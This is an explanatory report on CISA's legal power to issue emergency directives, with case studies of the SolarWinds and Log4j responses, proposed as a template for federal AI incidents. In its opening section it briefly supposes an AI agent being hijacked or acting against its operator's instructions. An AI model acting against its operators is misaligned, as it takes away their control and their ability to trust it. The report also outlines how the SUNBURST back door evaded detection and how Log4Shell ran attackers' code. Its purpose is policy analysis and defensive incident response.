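# CISA emergency directives as a template for responding to AI incidents in federal systems

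## What CISA's directives are and the law behind them

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends the computer networks of about 100 civilian federal agencies, including the tax service and the Social Security Administration. It can issue compulsory orders, called directives, that require every civilian agency to disconnect a product, install an update or search its systems for an intruder. The deadlines can be very short. One directive issued on a Sunday in December 2020 required a report by noon on Monday.

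CISA issues two kinds of directives. An emergency directive responds to a specific and serious threat, and CISA must keep its duration as short as possible. A binding operational directive sets a standing requirement, such as a deadline for fixing security flaws. Federal law (44 U.S.C. 3553) authorizes both kinds, which bind agencies but not their suppliers.

Congress wrote that section with stolen data and insecure networks in mind. Agencies now also use AI systems, including AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on computers, often with their own accounts and permissions. An attacker could hijack one of these systems, or one could act against its operator's instructions without an attacker. Whether CISA could order agencies to repair such a system or remove it from federal networks depends first on wording from 2014 and 2015.

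### Who runs security in a civilian agency

Under section 3554 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, the head of each agency is responsible for protecting the agency's information and information systems in proportion to the harm that a breach could do. That includes systems that a contractor runs for the agency. Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, made the same point in a remark that Senator Mark Warner read into the Congressional Record (2015): "Legally, each agency and department head has the responsibility for their own system."

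The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget, sets security policies for agencies and oversees their compliance. DHS makes sure agencies carry out those policies, and CISA does this work within DHS. CISA monitors agencies, runs the center that receives their incident reports, and lends them tools and technical help. Since January 2021 it may also hunt for threats inside their systems without asking permission or giving notice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards for federal systems, and CISA may not issue a directive that conflicts with them.

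OMB can enforce security standards by recommending a cut or an increase in an agency's funding, or by taking administrative control of its information resources. Senator Susan Collins told the Senate in July 2015 that the evidence of OMB actually doing this was "pretty slim". CISA, which knows about the threats, has no such power over another agency's budget, but it can issue directives.

### Why Congress added an emergency power

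The older of the two powers, issuing binding operational directives, was given to DHS by the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which became law on December 18 of that year. DHS issued its first directive in May 2015, on critical vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems.

By then, in one of the worst breaches in the government's history, attackers had taken personal data on more than 21 million people, including background investigations for security clearances, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). On July 22, 2015, Collins, Warner and four other senators introduced a bill in response. The Congressional Record shows that Collins based her case on a warning from OPM's inspector general, who had reported in the fall of 2014 that OPM should shut down parts of its network because they were so insecure. OPM did nothing, and DHS had no authority to step in. She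 pointed out that the director of the National Security Agency could shut down an insecure military network himself.

Collins also said that once DHS knew which malicious software to look for, five agencies could block it at once because they had the latest version of EINSTEIN, the department's system for detecting and blocking intrusions. For every other civilian agency, DHS had to telephone the chief information officer with the technical details, and that officer then had to search the agency's networks. She called this "telephone tag". Officials at the DHS monitoring center had told her that agencies sometimes responded to such calls with near indifference. Warner said the remedy would let the Secretary "direct--not request" that agencies fix their systems.

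The OPM story is a slightly awkward argument for the new power, because the inspector general's warning came before the 2014 act became law. By July 2015 DHS could already issue binding operational directives, and the act listed "the mitigation of exigent risks" among their uses. DHS could arguably have used one on a network like OPM's. Collins herself said the bill would "strengthen and streamline" the authority Congress had granted the year before. The bill added an order that doesn't have to implement an existing OMB policy and that can require any lawful action on a system's operation.

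The July bill already had the trigger that is now law, a "substantial threat" to an agency's information security, according to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service. Congress enacted the power that December as section 229 of the cybersecurity part of *H. R. 2029*, a large year-end spending law. The power received little of the attention paid to the legislation. The *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2015), published in the Congressional Record, explains the legislation's purpose mostly in terms of companies and the government voluntarily sharing information on threats.

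DHS did not use the emergency power for the next three years. The earliest emergency directive in *Cybersecurity Directives*, CISA's public list, dates from January 22, 2019 and concerns tampering with the internet's address system. The list includes twelve more issued by August 2025. Congress amended other parts of section 3553 in 2018, 2019 and 2021. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, current to mid-2026, lists no change to the emergency power since 2015, so any use of it on an AI agent would rest on the original text.

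### How the two kinds of directive differ

The triggers for the two types of directive overlap considerably. Under the U.S. Code, a binding operational directive must address a "known or reasonably suspected information security threat, vulnerability, or risk". An emergency directive requires a threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. A general risk, with no particular event behind it, is therefore enough for a binding operational directive but probably not for an emergency directive.

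Binding operational directives and emergency directives differ more clearly in how long they last. Congress set no time limit on a binding operational directive, which stays in force until DHS or OMB revises or revokes it. CISA must specify how long an emergency directive will last and keep that period as short as practicable.

Emergency directives and binding operational directives also differ in purpose. According to CISA's *Cybersecurity Governance*, an emergency directive is meant to help agencies put their most endangered systems first and to tell them what to do when no software update exists yet. A binding operational directive turns policy into routine. BOD 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued in June, requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and lets them defer the rest.

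OMB also has more control over standing directives than over emergency ones. It may revise or repeal a binding operational directive that departs from its policies. Subsection (h), which authorizes emergency directives, gives OMB no equivalent power to revise or repeal them, although DHS exercises all its authority under section 3553 subject to the president's direction and in coordination with OMB.

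In practice, the uses of emergency and binding operational directives overlap. During the three years when DHS issued no emergency directives, it also used binding operational directives for pressing problems, including a threat to network equipment in September 2016. Requirements can also move from an emergency directive to a standing one. In January 2026 CISA closed ten emergency directives from 2019 to 2024, the most it had ever closed at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*. CISA explained that agencies had either already done the work or now had to do it under a standing directive on flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*. The same sequence looks sensible for an order about AI, with a quick disconnection first and a permanent rule later.

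### What CISA can order in an emergency

Subsection (h)(1) is a single long sentence, and it is worth taking in pieces.

CISA can issue an emergency directive in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that represents "a substantial threat to the information security of ...". Reasonable suspicion is enough, so CISA does not have to wait for proof of a break-in. A vulnerability can qualify before anyone has exploited it, and the threat need only affect a single agency. Congress did not define "substantial" but required DHS to set thresholds and criteria in its own procedures.

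"Information security" is defined as protecting information and information systems from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, so that the information stays intact, confidential and available. This covers a hijacked AI agent fairly easily. The definition is harder to apply when an AI system goes wrong with no attacker involved, because it is unclear whether what the system did was "unauthorized."

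Once the trigger is met, DHS "may issue an emergency directive to the head of an agency". The word "may" means the department has no duty to act, even when a threat is plainly substantial. Because the directive is addressed to the agency head, it affects a software company only through what the company's government customers do in response.

A directive can require the agency head to take "any lawful action with respect to the operation of the information system". This phrase, the broadest in the subsection, covers disconnecting a machine, installing an update, resetting passwords and copying a computer's memory for investigators, whatever kind of software is involved. On a natural reading, "lawful" means that a directive gives the agency head no new legal powers, so CISA could not use one to make an agency do something that another statute forbids.

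The system must collect, process, store, transmit or otherwise maintain agency information, but it need not belong to the agency. Congress expressly included systems "used or operated by another entity on behalf of an agency", which covers systems run by contractors and cloud companies. That phrase will matter a great deal for AI, because many agencies use hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers and are reached over a network. It can be hard to tell whether a given supplier is acting "on behalf of" the agency or just selling it a service.

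FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes commercial cloud services for agency use, has an established process for directives that apply to cloud companies, described in its *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives*. It requires the providers it has certified to report, collects their answers and passes them to the agencies. It tells agencies not to contact those providers one by one, since that duplicates work and slows the response. This is a change from January 2021, when CISA told each agency in its guidance on the SolarWinds breach to list its outside systems and contact the providers directly. A single channel should be faster if hundreds of government offices depend on the same hosted AI model, but it only covers providers that FedRAMP has certified.

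The emergency power does not cover national security systems, or Defense Department and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a debilitating impact on those organizations' missions.

### The conditions on an emergency order

Subsection (h)(2) is a list of things DHS must do in return for this power. Some of them apply before any emergency:

- DHS must set procedures for when it may issue a directive. It does this in coordination with OMB, and consults federal contractors as appropriate. The procedures have to cover thresholds, privacy and civil liberties, and notice to third parties that an order might affect.
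- It must consider NIST's standards and make sure that no directive conflicts with the federal standards based on them. If a directive implements NIST standards, it must consult NIST's director.

The rest concern the order itself:

- DHS must specify the reasons for the action it requires, and how long the directive will last.
- It must use "the least intrusive means possible under the circumstances" to secure the systems.
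- It must limit the directive to "the shortest period practicable".
- It must notify OMB's director and the head of every affected agency immediately when it issues the directive.
- By February 1 each year it must report to committees of both houses of Congress on the specific actions it has taken under this power.

The duty to notify is weaker than a duty to ask. Neither OMB nor the agency head has to agree before an order takes effect, which is how CISA can act over a weekend. The wording on third parties is also fairly loose. DHS's procedures have to provide for notice to them, but Congress did not say that the notice must come first. (For binding operational directives it went further, and added a clause in 2019 to make clear that section 3553 does not oblige DHS to warn a private company beforehand.)

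CISA's *ED 21-01*, the December 2020 order on the network-management software SolarWinds Orion, shows how the agency handles these duties. CISA gave three reasons for acting: attackers were already exploiting the software, agencies' systems were at high risk of compromise, and a successful compromise would have grave effects. It also wrote that disconnecting the affected products was the only known way to reduce the danger. That statement addresses the "least intrusive means" test, which compares an order with the alternatives available at the time. If a supplier could fix a compromised AI system in an hour, CISA would find it harder to justify an order to switch it off everywhere for a month.

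CISA set no end date for the order. It would last until all agencies had applied a patch that did not yet exist, or until CISA ended it in some other way. It was one of the ten directives that CISA closed in January 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*, so it had remained in effect for about five years. That is hard to reconcile with "the shortest period practicable". The harm was probably small, since agencies have little left to do once they have carried out an order. But an order that kept a widely used AI system offline would do more harm every week, so an open-ended duration would be a real problem.

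### The purposes that an order may serve

Subsection (h)(4) narrows the power again. Whatever the threat, DHS may use an emergency directive only for one of two purposes.

One is to protect agency information from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The definition of information security lists the same harms, but here they apply only to the agency's information.

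The other is to require agencies to remedy or protect against "identified information security risks". The risk must concern information that an agency or its contractor collects or maintains, or "that portion of an information system" that an agency or its contractor uses or operates. So if a company serves federal agencies and private customers from the same computers, CISA could order agencies to secure or stop using the part that serves them, but it could not use the directive to control what the company does for its private customers.

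Together, (h)(1) and (h)(4) let CISA order almost any lawful action on a system, but the agency must be able to identify a security risk to federal information or federal systems. A general worry that an AI product is unreliable, biased or bad for the public would not be enough.

### Who issues the order and who must comply

Section 3553 gives all of these powers to "the Secretary", meaning the Secretary of Homeland Security. In practice CISA's director signs the directives, which CISA bases on section 2205(3) of the Homeland Security Act (U.S. Code, *Enhancement of Federal and non-Federal cybersecurity*). Under that provision, the director "shall" fulfill the Secretary's responsibilities to protect federal information systems under the part of Title 44 that contains both directive powers. The provision doesn't mention either kind of directive by name. A second provision (U.S. Code, *Title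 6—Domestic Security*) also has the director carry out the Secretary's responsibilities to secure federal systems, and makes the director answerable to the Secretary. Nick Andersen was acting director in November 2026, according to *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026).

If a threat is imminent and a directive would probably be too slow, the Secretary can authorize the use of the department's own intrusion-blocking tools on agency systems. Congress gave this power only to the Secretary, not to the director.

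Section 3554 makes each agency head responsible for complying with both operational and emergency directives, which it lists in separate clauses. An agency head who ignores either kind is breaking the law, but section 3553 sets no penalty and leaves OMB to hold the agency accountable.

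## SolarWinds, December 2020: an order to disconnect

On the night of Sunday, December 13, 2020, CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01, which ordered every federal civilian agency to disconnect SolarWinds' Orion software from its networks. Russian intelligence had been using Orion, a network-management product, for months to break into government networks. An order about a hijacked AI system would probably also start with a disconnection, so the directive is the natural first precedent to examine.

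### How the tampered update worked

Orion shows administrators which devices and processes are using the most resources on a network, to help them keep it running. Defense One's *Feds Race to Turn Off SolarWinds Products Amid Biggest Hack in Years* listed purchases by most cabinet departments, including purchases by the IRS and the FBI. Orion also uses and stores passwords for other systems, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

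The attackers began with the supplier, SolarWinds, and were inside its network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In October 2019 they made harmless changes to Orion, apparently to test whether they could. On February 20, 2020, they began inserting a real back door, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. They altered the software during the build, the automated step that turns source code into a finished product, and left the source code itself unchanged. SolarWinds then signed the tampered file with its digital certificate and sent it out as a normal update.

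The file did nothing for up to two weeks after installation. Then it checked the machine for antivirus and forensic tools and contacted an internet domain that the attackers controlled, sending an encoded version of the victim's network name so they could choose which victims to pursue. On those machines the attackers could copy files, run programs and switch off services, while the traffic looked like Orion's ordinary reports to SolarWinds. The security company FireEye described these details in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, which made the attack public.

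The attackers moved from Orion to other machines, then abused agencies' login systems to read email in Microsoft's cloud. In *Modernizing the Federal Civilian Approach to Cybersecurity*, CISA officials Wales and Goldstein (2021) told a House subcommittee that the attackers seemed to be mainly after sensitive but unclassified communications. They called the nearly 18,000 organizations that received the tampered software "exposed", and the much smaller number that the attackers then entered "compromised". SolarWinds later put the compromised group at fewer than 100 customers. That group included nine federal agencies. Suderman (2021) reported in *SolarWinds hackers gained access to high-level Homeland Security emails* that CISA's own parent department was also a victim. In April 2021 the US government attributed the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

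### More than eight months unnoticed

SolarWinds signed the tampered file on March 24, 2020, and customers could download it from late March until early June. GAO dates the first discovery of the campaign to November. SolarWinds learned of it on December 12, and CISA issued its directive the next day, 264 days after SolarWinds signed the file.

Several organizations came close to finding the back door sooner. In late May 2020 the Justice Department noticed a server with a trial copy of Orion communicating with an unfamiliar system, according to a Wired report quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. The department called in the security firm Mandiant, but nobody grasped the scale of what the department had found. In October the security company Palo Alto Networks blocked an attack through its own Orion server and told SolarWinds, but thought the incident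 was isolated. SolarWinds has also identified two earlier customer complaints that may have been connected, both of which it investigated without finding the back door.

Federal defenses were poorly placed to detect the operation, and CISA learned of it from a private company. CyberScoop reported that Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, told senators the government had relied for a decade largely on sensors at the edge of its networks. The attackers worked through servers in the United States and imitated legitimate traffic, so those sensors had little to detect.

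### The order of December 13

The directive was the fifth that CISA had issued under the emergency power, according to the press release that CISA (2020) put out that night. CISA set out the work in this order:

1. Agencies with trained staff and the right tools to hand had to copy the memory or operating system of every machine running Orion. They also had to look for new user accounts and for unfamiliar outside domains that only a few machines had contacted. Other agencies skipped this step.
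2. Every affected agency had to disconnect Orion or power it down immediately. It also had to block outside traffic to and from any machine that had ever run the software, and remove any accounts that the attackers controlled.
3. By noon Eastern time on Monday, agencies had to report any of the known malicious files as an incident. Each department's chief information officer also had to attest that the affected devices were disconnected or off.
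4. Once the attackers' accounts and footholds were gone, the agency had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised. It had to rebuild those machines from trusted sources and reset every password that Orion had used or stored.

Copying came first because the contents of a computer's memory disappear when the power goes off, along with much of the evidence of what an intruder did. But copying takes time, during which the intruder may still be connected. CISA later explained that for agencies that could take copies, or were looking for a contractor who could, "disconnected" meant off the network but still powered on. Other agencies were to switch the machine off.

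The last step, rebuilding everything Orion monitored, could have meant rebuilding most of an agency's computers, because Orion can monitor most of an agency's network. In January, CISA replaced that requirement with one to rebuild the machines that ran Orion and reset the accounts it used.

### Naming the target and banning its return

CISA told agencies to disconnect versions 2019.4 through 2020.2.1 HF1 ("HF" stands for hotfix, a small repair release). An administrator can look up a version number quickly, so agencies could act before examining any files. For incident reports, CISA gave the name of the tampered file and its hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the hash, so a match is very strong evidence that a machine holds that exact file. CISA also gave the name and location of a second file, which FireEye associated with a later stage of the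 attack.

CISA based its order to disconnect on a range of software versions and used the hash only for reports. A version range usually includes some clean software, so CISA accepted that some harmless copies would be switched off. A hash would have missed any variant, and FireEye had found the back door in files with several different hashes, so an agency that found no match couldn't assume it was safe. Defense One gave a narrower range at the time, starting at 2019.4 HF5. The wider range still seems right, because on that Sunday night nobody knew how long the tampering had gone on.

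CISA also prohibited agencies from reinstalling Orion, or reconnecting the Windows machines that had run it to their main network, until CISA gave further instructions. SolarWinds was meanwhile urging customers to update to version 2020.2.1 HF1, one of the versions CISA had just ordered agencies to disconnect.

The ban was well founded. FireEye warned that installing an update over an infected copy could overwrite evidence and leave other back doors in place. CISA pointed out in its later guidance that the attackers had had long, secret access to the process SolarWinds used to build Orion. They probably knew of other weaknesses, which would remain after the malicious code was removed. Because the build system was under suspicion, SolarWinds' own assurance that it had fixed the problem wasn't enough. The National Security Agency (NSA) examined the next version, 2020.2.1 HF2, and verified that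 the malicious code was gone.

CISA's caution kept agencies from fixing known flaws for a time. SolarWinds released HF2 on December 15. Three days later, in the first of the supplements collected in its *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020), CISA let agencies reconnect certain older, clean versions but still barred them from installing patches. Agencies that reconnected had to formally accept the risk of running software with known flaws. On December 30, CISA required every copy still connected to have HF2 by close of business the next day.

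### How CISA narrowed the order

The December 18 supplement listed a handful of versions in the original range, from 2019.4 HF5 to 2020.2 HF1, as containing the back door, and five older ones as clean. An agency could reconnect a copy of a clean version only if that copy had never run an affected version and a search of the agency's systems had found no trace of the attackers. The agency also had to block all internet traffic to and from the machine and send the logs to its security team.

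On January 6, 2021, CISA sorted networks into three categories. It defined a network broadly, as any group of machines that shared account credentials or a trust relationship with Orion.

| Category | What had happened on the network | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It had never run an affected version | Use Orion, with the latest version and extra security |
| 2 | It had run an affected version, but forensic work showed at most an initial contact with the attackers' servers | Report to CISA, then rebuild Orion from scratch |
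| 3 | There was evidence that the attackers had gone further | Keep the machines disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding |

If an agency could neither do forensic work nor search for traces of the attackers, it had to assume they had got in, report the breach to CISA and get help finding a contractor.

Agencies could return Orion to service only under strict conditions. Orion was not allowed to communicate outside its own management network, and copies on agency premises could not have permissions from cloud accounts. Agencies had to keep 180 days of logs, monitor them actively and install every later update within 48 hours of its release. Agencies rebuilding an affected copy also had to change every password that Orion had used. CISA warned that even HF2 might carry some risk, and left each agency to decide whether to accept it.

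From December 18, agencies also had to ask the outside companies hosting their information about copies of Orion. FedRAMP was coordinating with the providers it had authorized, but CISA knew that companies outside the program hosted some federal systems. In January, CISA decided that a federal agency hosting another agency's systems would report on them. If the host was a commercial company, the customer agency had to report, naming the service and its own affected systems and describing the data involved. The directive did not require the company itself to report, and GAO noted that contract terms can limit what providers may share about an incident. An agency that rents a hosted AI model would similarly depend on its supplier's answers.

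The last supplement, dated April 22, 2021, covered agencies with networks where the attackers had gone beyond the first contact. CISA gave these agencies detailed instructions directly and required them to finish by noon on July 16, or within 90 days of discovering such activity if they found it later.

### How well agencies carried it out

Wales and Goldstein testified on March 10, 2021 that "100% of devices running affected versions" were offline within 72 hours. Eight days later, in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, Wales (2021) told the Senate that the figure was 100% of the agencies that had reported using an affected version. This wording is safer because CISA relied on agencies to know what they had and report it. Neither figure shows how many agencies met the Monday deadline, which fell more than two days before the 72 hours ended.

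GAO's account of the later steps is less clear. A CISA official told its auditors that "the majority" of agencies with affected versions had completed the required steps and reported. GAO also collected the responses that 23 large civilian agencies had given CISA. Five reported suspicious activity on their networks, 14 reported none, and four answered "not applicable" or left the question blank. Eighteen said they had carried out forensic analysis, and the other five did not answer.

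Incomplete logs limited the agencies' investigations. Eleven of the 23 agencies had enough data to work out what might have happened in their cloud systems over the previous 180 days. Six did not, one couldn't tell, and five gave no usable answer. Officials told GAO that some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. Even 180 days of logs, counted back from December 13, would start on June 16, when the tampered updates were no longer available for download, so they would miss the weeks when an agency had installed the back door. Some of the 14 agencies that saw nothing suspicious may therefore have been compromised.

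Getting the intruders out took much longer than disconnecting the software. By August 2021, four agencies had completed or planned to complete CISA's instructions for removing them, each with some departures from the guidance. Another four had done only the preparatory investigation, because their findings did not require more. CISA was still reviewing the reports.

CISA lacked adequate backup communications, staff and secure space for its response, according to *CISA Made Progress but Resources, Staffing, and Technology Challenges Hinder Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation*, an audit by the DHS inspector general. The lack of backup communications looks especially bad because the intruders were reading the department's email.

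### Five years in force

CISA announced on January 8, 2026, that it had closed the directive along with nine others, according to *CISA closes 10 emergency directives as vulnerability catalog takes over*, a news story reposted by a forum moderator, Jasper_The_Rasper (2026). Seven of the ten concerned specific software flaws that are now in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, HSToday reported. CISA said the other three, including the SolarWinds order, had achieved their objectives, that their requirements no longer matched the risk, and that changes in practice had made them obsolete, according to a statement quoted in The Record's *CISA sunsets 10 emergency directives thanks to evolution of exploited vulnerabilities catalog*.

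Over those five years, some parts of the order fit the rule of the shortest practicable period better than others. The blanket disconnection ended after five days for the clean versions and after 24 days for networks with no sign of further intrusion. Removing the attackers took until at least the summer of 2021, which seems reasonable given how well they were hidden. It is hard to see an emergency after that. Much of what remained was routine, like the 48-hour limit for updates and the 180 days of logs, and CISA could have moved those rules into a binding operational directive.

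GAO warned in January 2022 that the attackers might still have undiscovered access, and the 90-day deadline for later discoveries depended on a directive being in force. That might justify keeping the order in force for another year or two. One problem was that, unless CISA stepped in, the order would end only when every agency had applied the patch. Read literally, that condition might never have been met, because an agency that gave up Orion altogether would never apply the patch. A fixed review date would have worked better.

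### What the order achieved

The directive succeeded in getting the product off government networks quickly. According to CISA, the agencies that knew they had the tampered software removed it in three days. CISA also published the order, partly so that private companies could check whether they had been exposed.

The order did much less to stop the spying. The attackers had taken their code out of SolarWinds' build system in June, so by December there were no new infected updates to block. FireEye found that the attackers routinely removed their back doors once they had legitimate remote access. Disconnecting Orion didn't stop an intruder from signing in with a real account and reading email in the cloud, and CISA didn't release its tool for spotting compromised accounts until December 24. The attackers also had ways in other than Orion. Wales told the Senate about victims whose Microsoft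 accounts they had entered before SolarWinds shipped the back door.

Private companies also helped shut down the back door. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that control of the attackers' domain seemed to have changed hands by December 15, and the domain company GoDaddy said it had worked with FireEye and Microsoft. According to FireEye's analysis, the back door would shut itself down permanently if the domain pointed it to certain internet addresses. Unlike a CISA directive, control of the domain could therefore, at least in principle, disable many copies around the world, including any in agencies that had not yet acted.

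HSToday reported that the department spent $93 million in fiscal year 2022 alone on the aftermath and on reducing vulnerabilities. CISA asked in its own reviews for a better view into agencies' networks and more authority to search them for intruders. Congress had granted some of that authority a few weeks after the directive.

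## Log4j, December 2021: an order to find and patch a hidden component

On December 17, 2021, a year after SolarWinds, CISA issued Emergency Directive 22-02 to address a flaw in Log4j, a free component that developers had built into thousands of other programs. Many agencies didn't know they were running it. Orion had a name, a version number and one supplier, so agencies knew what to disconnect. With Log4j, they first had to find the copies and then often had to wait for another company to fix them. Software companies can build an AI model into their products in much the same way, and an order about such a model would probably look more like this directive than the SolarWinds one.

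### A logging tool that ran attackers' code

Log4j keeps a program's log, the running record of errors, warnings, logins and other events. It works with programs written in Java, a common programming language, and volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. In July 2013 they accepted a feature that let Log4j look up information on other computers while it wrote a log entry. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, explain how attackers could abuse it:

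1. The attacker sends a short, specially formatted piece of text to any field that the program will log, such as the browser name that comes with a web request.
2. Log4j treats the text as an instruction and contacts the server named in it, which belongs to the attacker.
3. The server replies by pointing to some Java code.
4. The program downloads that code and runs it with its own permissions.

An attacker needs no password and no mistake by a user. MeriTalk reported that Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the attack took just 12 characters. Government analysts rated the flaw 10.0, the highest possible severity score. An attacker could even get in through a website that doesn't use Java, because the site might pass the attacker's text to a Java system behind it.

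Agencies could not easily tell where they had Log4j because it usually came inside other software. A developer might use one component that relied on a second, which used Log4j, and the buyer of the finished product would see none of this. Apache doesn't track who uses its free software, so there was no customer list to check. Common scanning methods often missed the more deeply nested copies, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

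### Two deadlines a day apart

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately to Apache on November 24. Apache's volunteers then wrote the fix in public, as open source projects usually do, and posted a test version on December 6. Three days later a Chinese security company described the flaw on the messaging service WeChat. The review board thought the company might have learned of the flaw from the test version, but could not confirm it.

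Five weeks earlier, CISA had issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, a standing order that created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog and required agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date.

| Date | What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2021 | The flaw became public | |
| December 10 | Apache released a fixed version, and CISA added the flaw to the catalog | Fix by December 24 |
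| December 13 | CISA opened a public list of affected products | |
| December 17 | CISA issued Emergency Directive 22-02 | Find affected software, then update, mitigate or remove it by 5 p.m. on December 23; report by 5 p.m. on December 28 |
| April 8, 2022 | CISA closed the directive | |

CISA's *Emergency Directive 22-02 Mitigate Apache Log4j Vulnerability* explains in a list of questions and answers why it overlapped with the standing directive. Apache had fixed Log4j, but each supplier still had to put the fixed version into its own products, and many had not. For those products, the standing directive only required agencies to install updates as they appeared. The emergency directive told agencies what to do in the meantime and which systems to deal with first. It also required them to update internet-facing devices immediately if a patch was already available, sooner than the standing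 directive did. Speed was still not the main reason for a second order, because the emergency deadline came only one day before the one in the catalog.

Researchers found more flaws in Log4j soon after the first fix. Those catalogued on December 14, 18 and 28 each led to another new version, so an agency that updated promptly might have had to patch Log4j four times over the holidays. The review board described the result as "patching fatigue".

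### What agencies had to do

CISA first required agencies to list every "solution stack" that accepted data from the internet. A solution stack is a set of connected hardware and software that can provide a service by itself. The stack behind a public website, for example, might include databases, firewalls and a login system. Listing whole stacks made sense because the vulnerable copy of Log4j could be several machines behind the public-facing one. CISA warned that regular scans would not find everything and that agencies might have to examine code and search by hand.

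Agencies then had to check all the software in those stacks against CISA's list of affected products. CISA kept the list on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and outside researchers and the Dutch government's cybersecurity agency helped to build it. If a product was missing, the agency had to ask CISA to add it. PubKGroup, a legal news service, reported that the list came to cover more than 2,800 commercial products. Sharing the work this way was clever, but a product's absence from the list didn't prove it was safe, since perhaps nobody had checked it yet.

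For each affected product, an agency had three choices:

- **Update it.** If the supplier had released a fix, the agency had to install it immediately.
- **Mitigate the risk.** If there was no fix and the agency could not do without the product, it could use a temporary measure from CISA's list.
- **Remove it from the network.** CISA accepted this as the only long-term alternative to updating.

Security teams in government and industry tried many temporary measures, including deleting the file with the vulnerable code and blocking the program's outgoing connections. The review board found these helpful in the short term, but they did not fix the underlying problem.

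Patching could not remove an attacker who had already broken in, so CISA told agencies to assume that every affected software stack was compromised and to keep looking for signs of an intrusion. By December 28, agencies had to report each affected application, including its supplier, its version and what they had done about it. They also had to confirm that CISA had an up-to-date list of their internet addresses.

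Each agency also had to keep its own inventory of the systems that contractors and cloud companies ran for it. It had to contact those providers directly, whether or not FedRAMP had authorized them. FedRAMP's current process is meant to avoid this duplication.

### Waiting for suppliers

"End users will be reliant on their vendors," Easterly said in a statement that CISA (2021) released on December 11. CISA could urge software companies to issue fixes but could not order them to, so how fast agencies could finish patching depended on those companies. Until a fix arrived, an agency could use a stopgap or take the product off its network, but removing a database or a remote-access system might stop a public service.

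The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had some of the leverage that CISA lacked. In January 2022 it warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from the Log4j flaw. The review board heard anecdotal reports that the warning led many companies to act. The two agencies had not coordinated the warning, and it concerned consumers' data, not the government's. Even so, the board recommended that other regulators use their powers to support CISA's guidance.

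A faulty AI model could be easier or harder to fix than Log4j, depending on where it runs. The supplier of a hosted model could repair it once for every customer, which nobody could do for Log4j. If companies had downloaded the model and built it into their own products, each would have to replace its own copy. If CISA wanted agencies to stop using a model, they would have to find every product that relied on it, even if the model was hosted. To do that, they would need inventories more detailed than a list of the AI products they have bought.

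### How far agencies got

On January 10, 2022, CISA's cybersecurity chief, Eric Goldstein, said agencies had fixed "thousands of vulnerable internet-connected assets", Federal News Network reported. He called the work the most dedicated federal effort on a flaw that CISA had ever seen. "Thousands" is hard to judge without a total, which agencies had struggled to establish. Outside researchers working through a DHS program found 17 previously unidentified vulnerable assets on the department's own networks. Goldstein also said that small and medium-sized agencies might need extensive resources to finish the work.

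Goldstein knew of no agency that attackers had compromised through the flaw. But CISA officials stressed that they couldn't see enough to assess its full impact, according to SC Media's *CISA sees low levels of Log4j exploitation against agencies and critical infrastructure*. They thought some attackers might already be inside networks, waiting for attention to fade.

CISA closed the directive after 16 weeks and moved the remaining work to the standing directive, which still required agencies to install every available update. That is much closer to "the shortest period practicable" than the five years CISA took to close the SolarWinds directive. It helped that CISA already had the catalog as a place to put the unfinished work.

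A standing requirement doesn't guarantee that agencies do the work, though. Every agency reported having a process for patching the most severe flaws first, according to OMB's *FISMA FY 2022 Annual Report to Congress* (2023). Yet in CISA's 48 assessments of especially important federal systems that year, the most common problem was patch management, as it had been the year before.

### The review board's findings

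President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to study major cyber incidents, and Log4j was its first case. The board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organizations and individuals and published its report in July 2022.

One cabinet department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks from the flaw, roughly a year's work for 16 full-time employees. The board heard that such efforts often lasted weeks or months and delayed other important work, including fixes for other flaws. Emergency orders can therefore make agencies less safe in other ways, which is a good reason to keep them rare and narrow.

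The board had expected to find serious damage but did not learn of any significant attacks through Log4j, on government or anyone else. It was cautious about drawing conclusions from this because many organizations kept no record of Log4j attacks, reporting was mostly voluntary, and no one collected the reports centrally.

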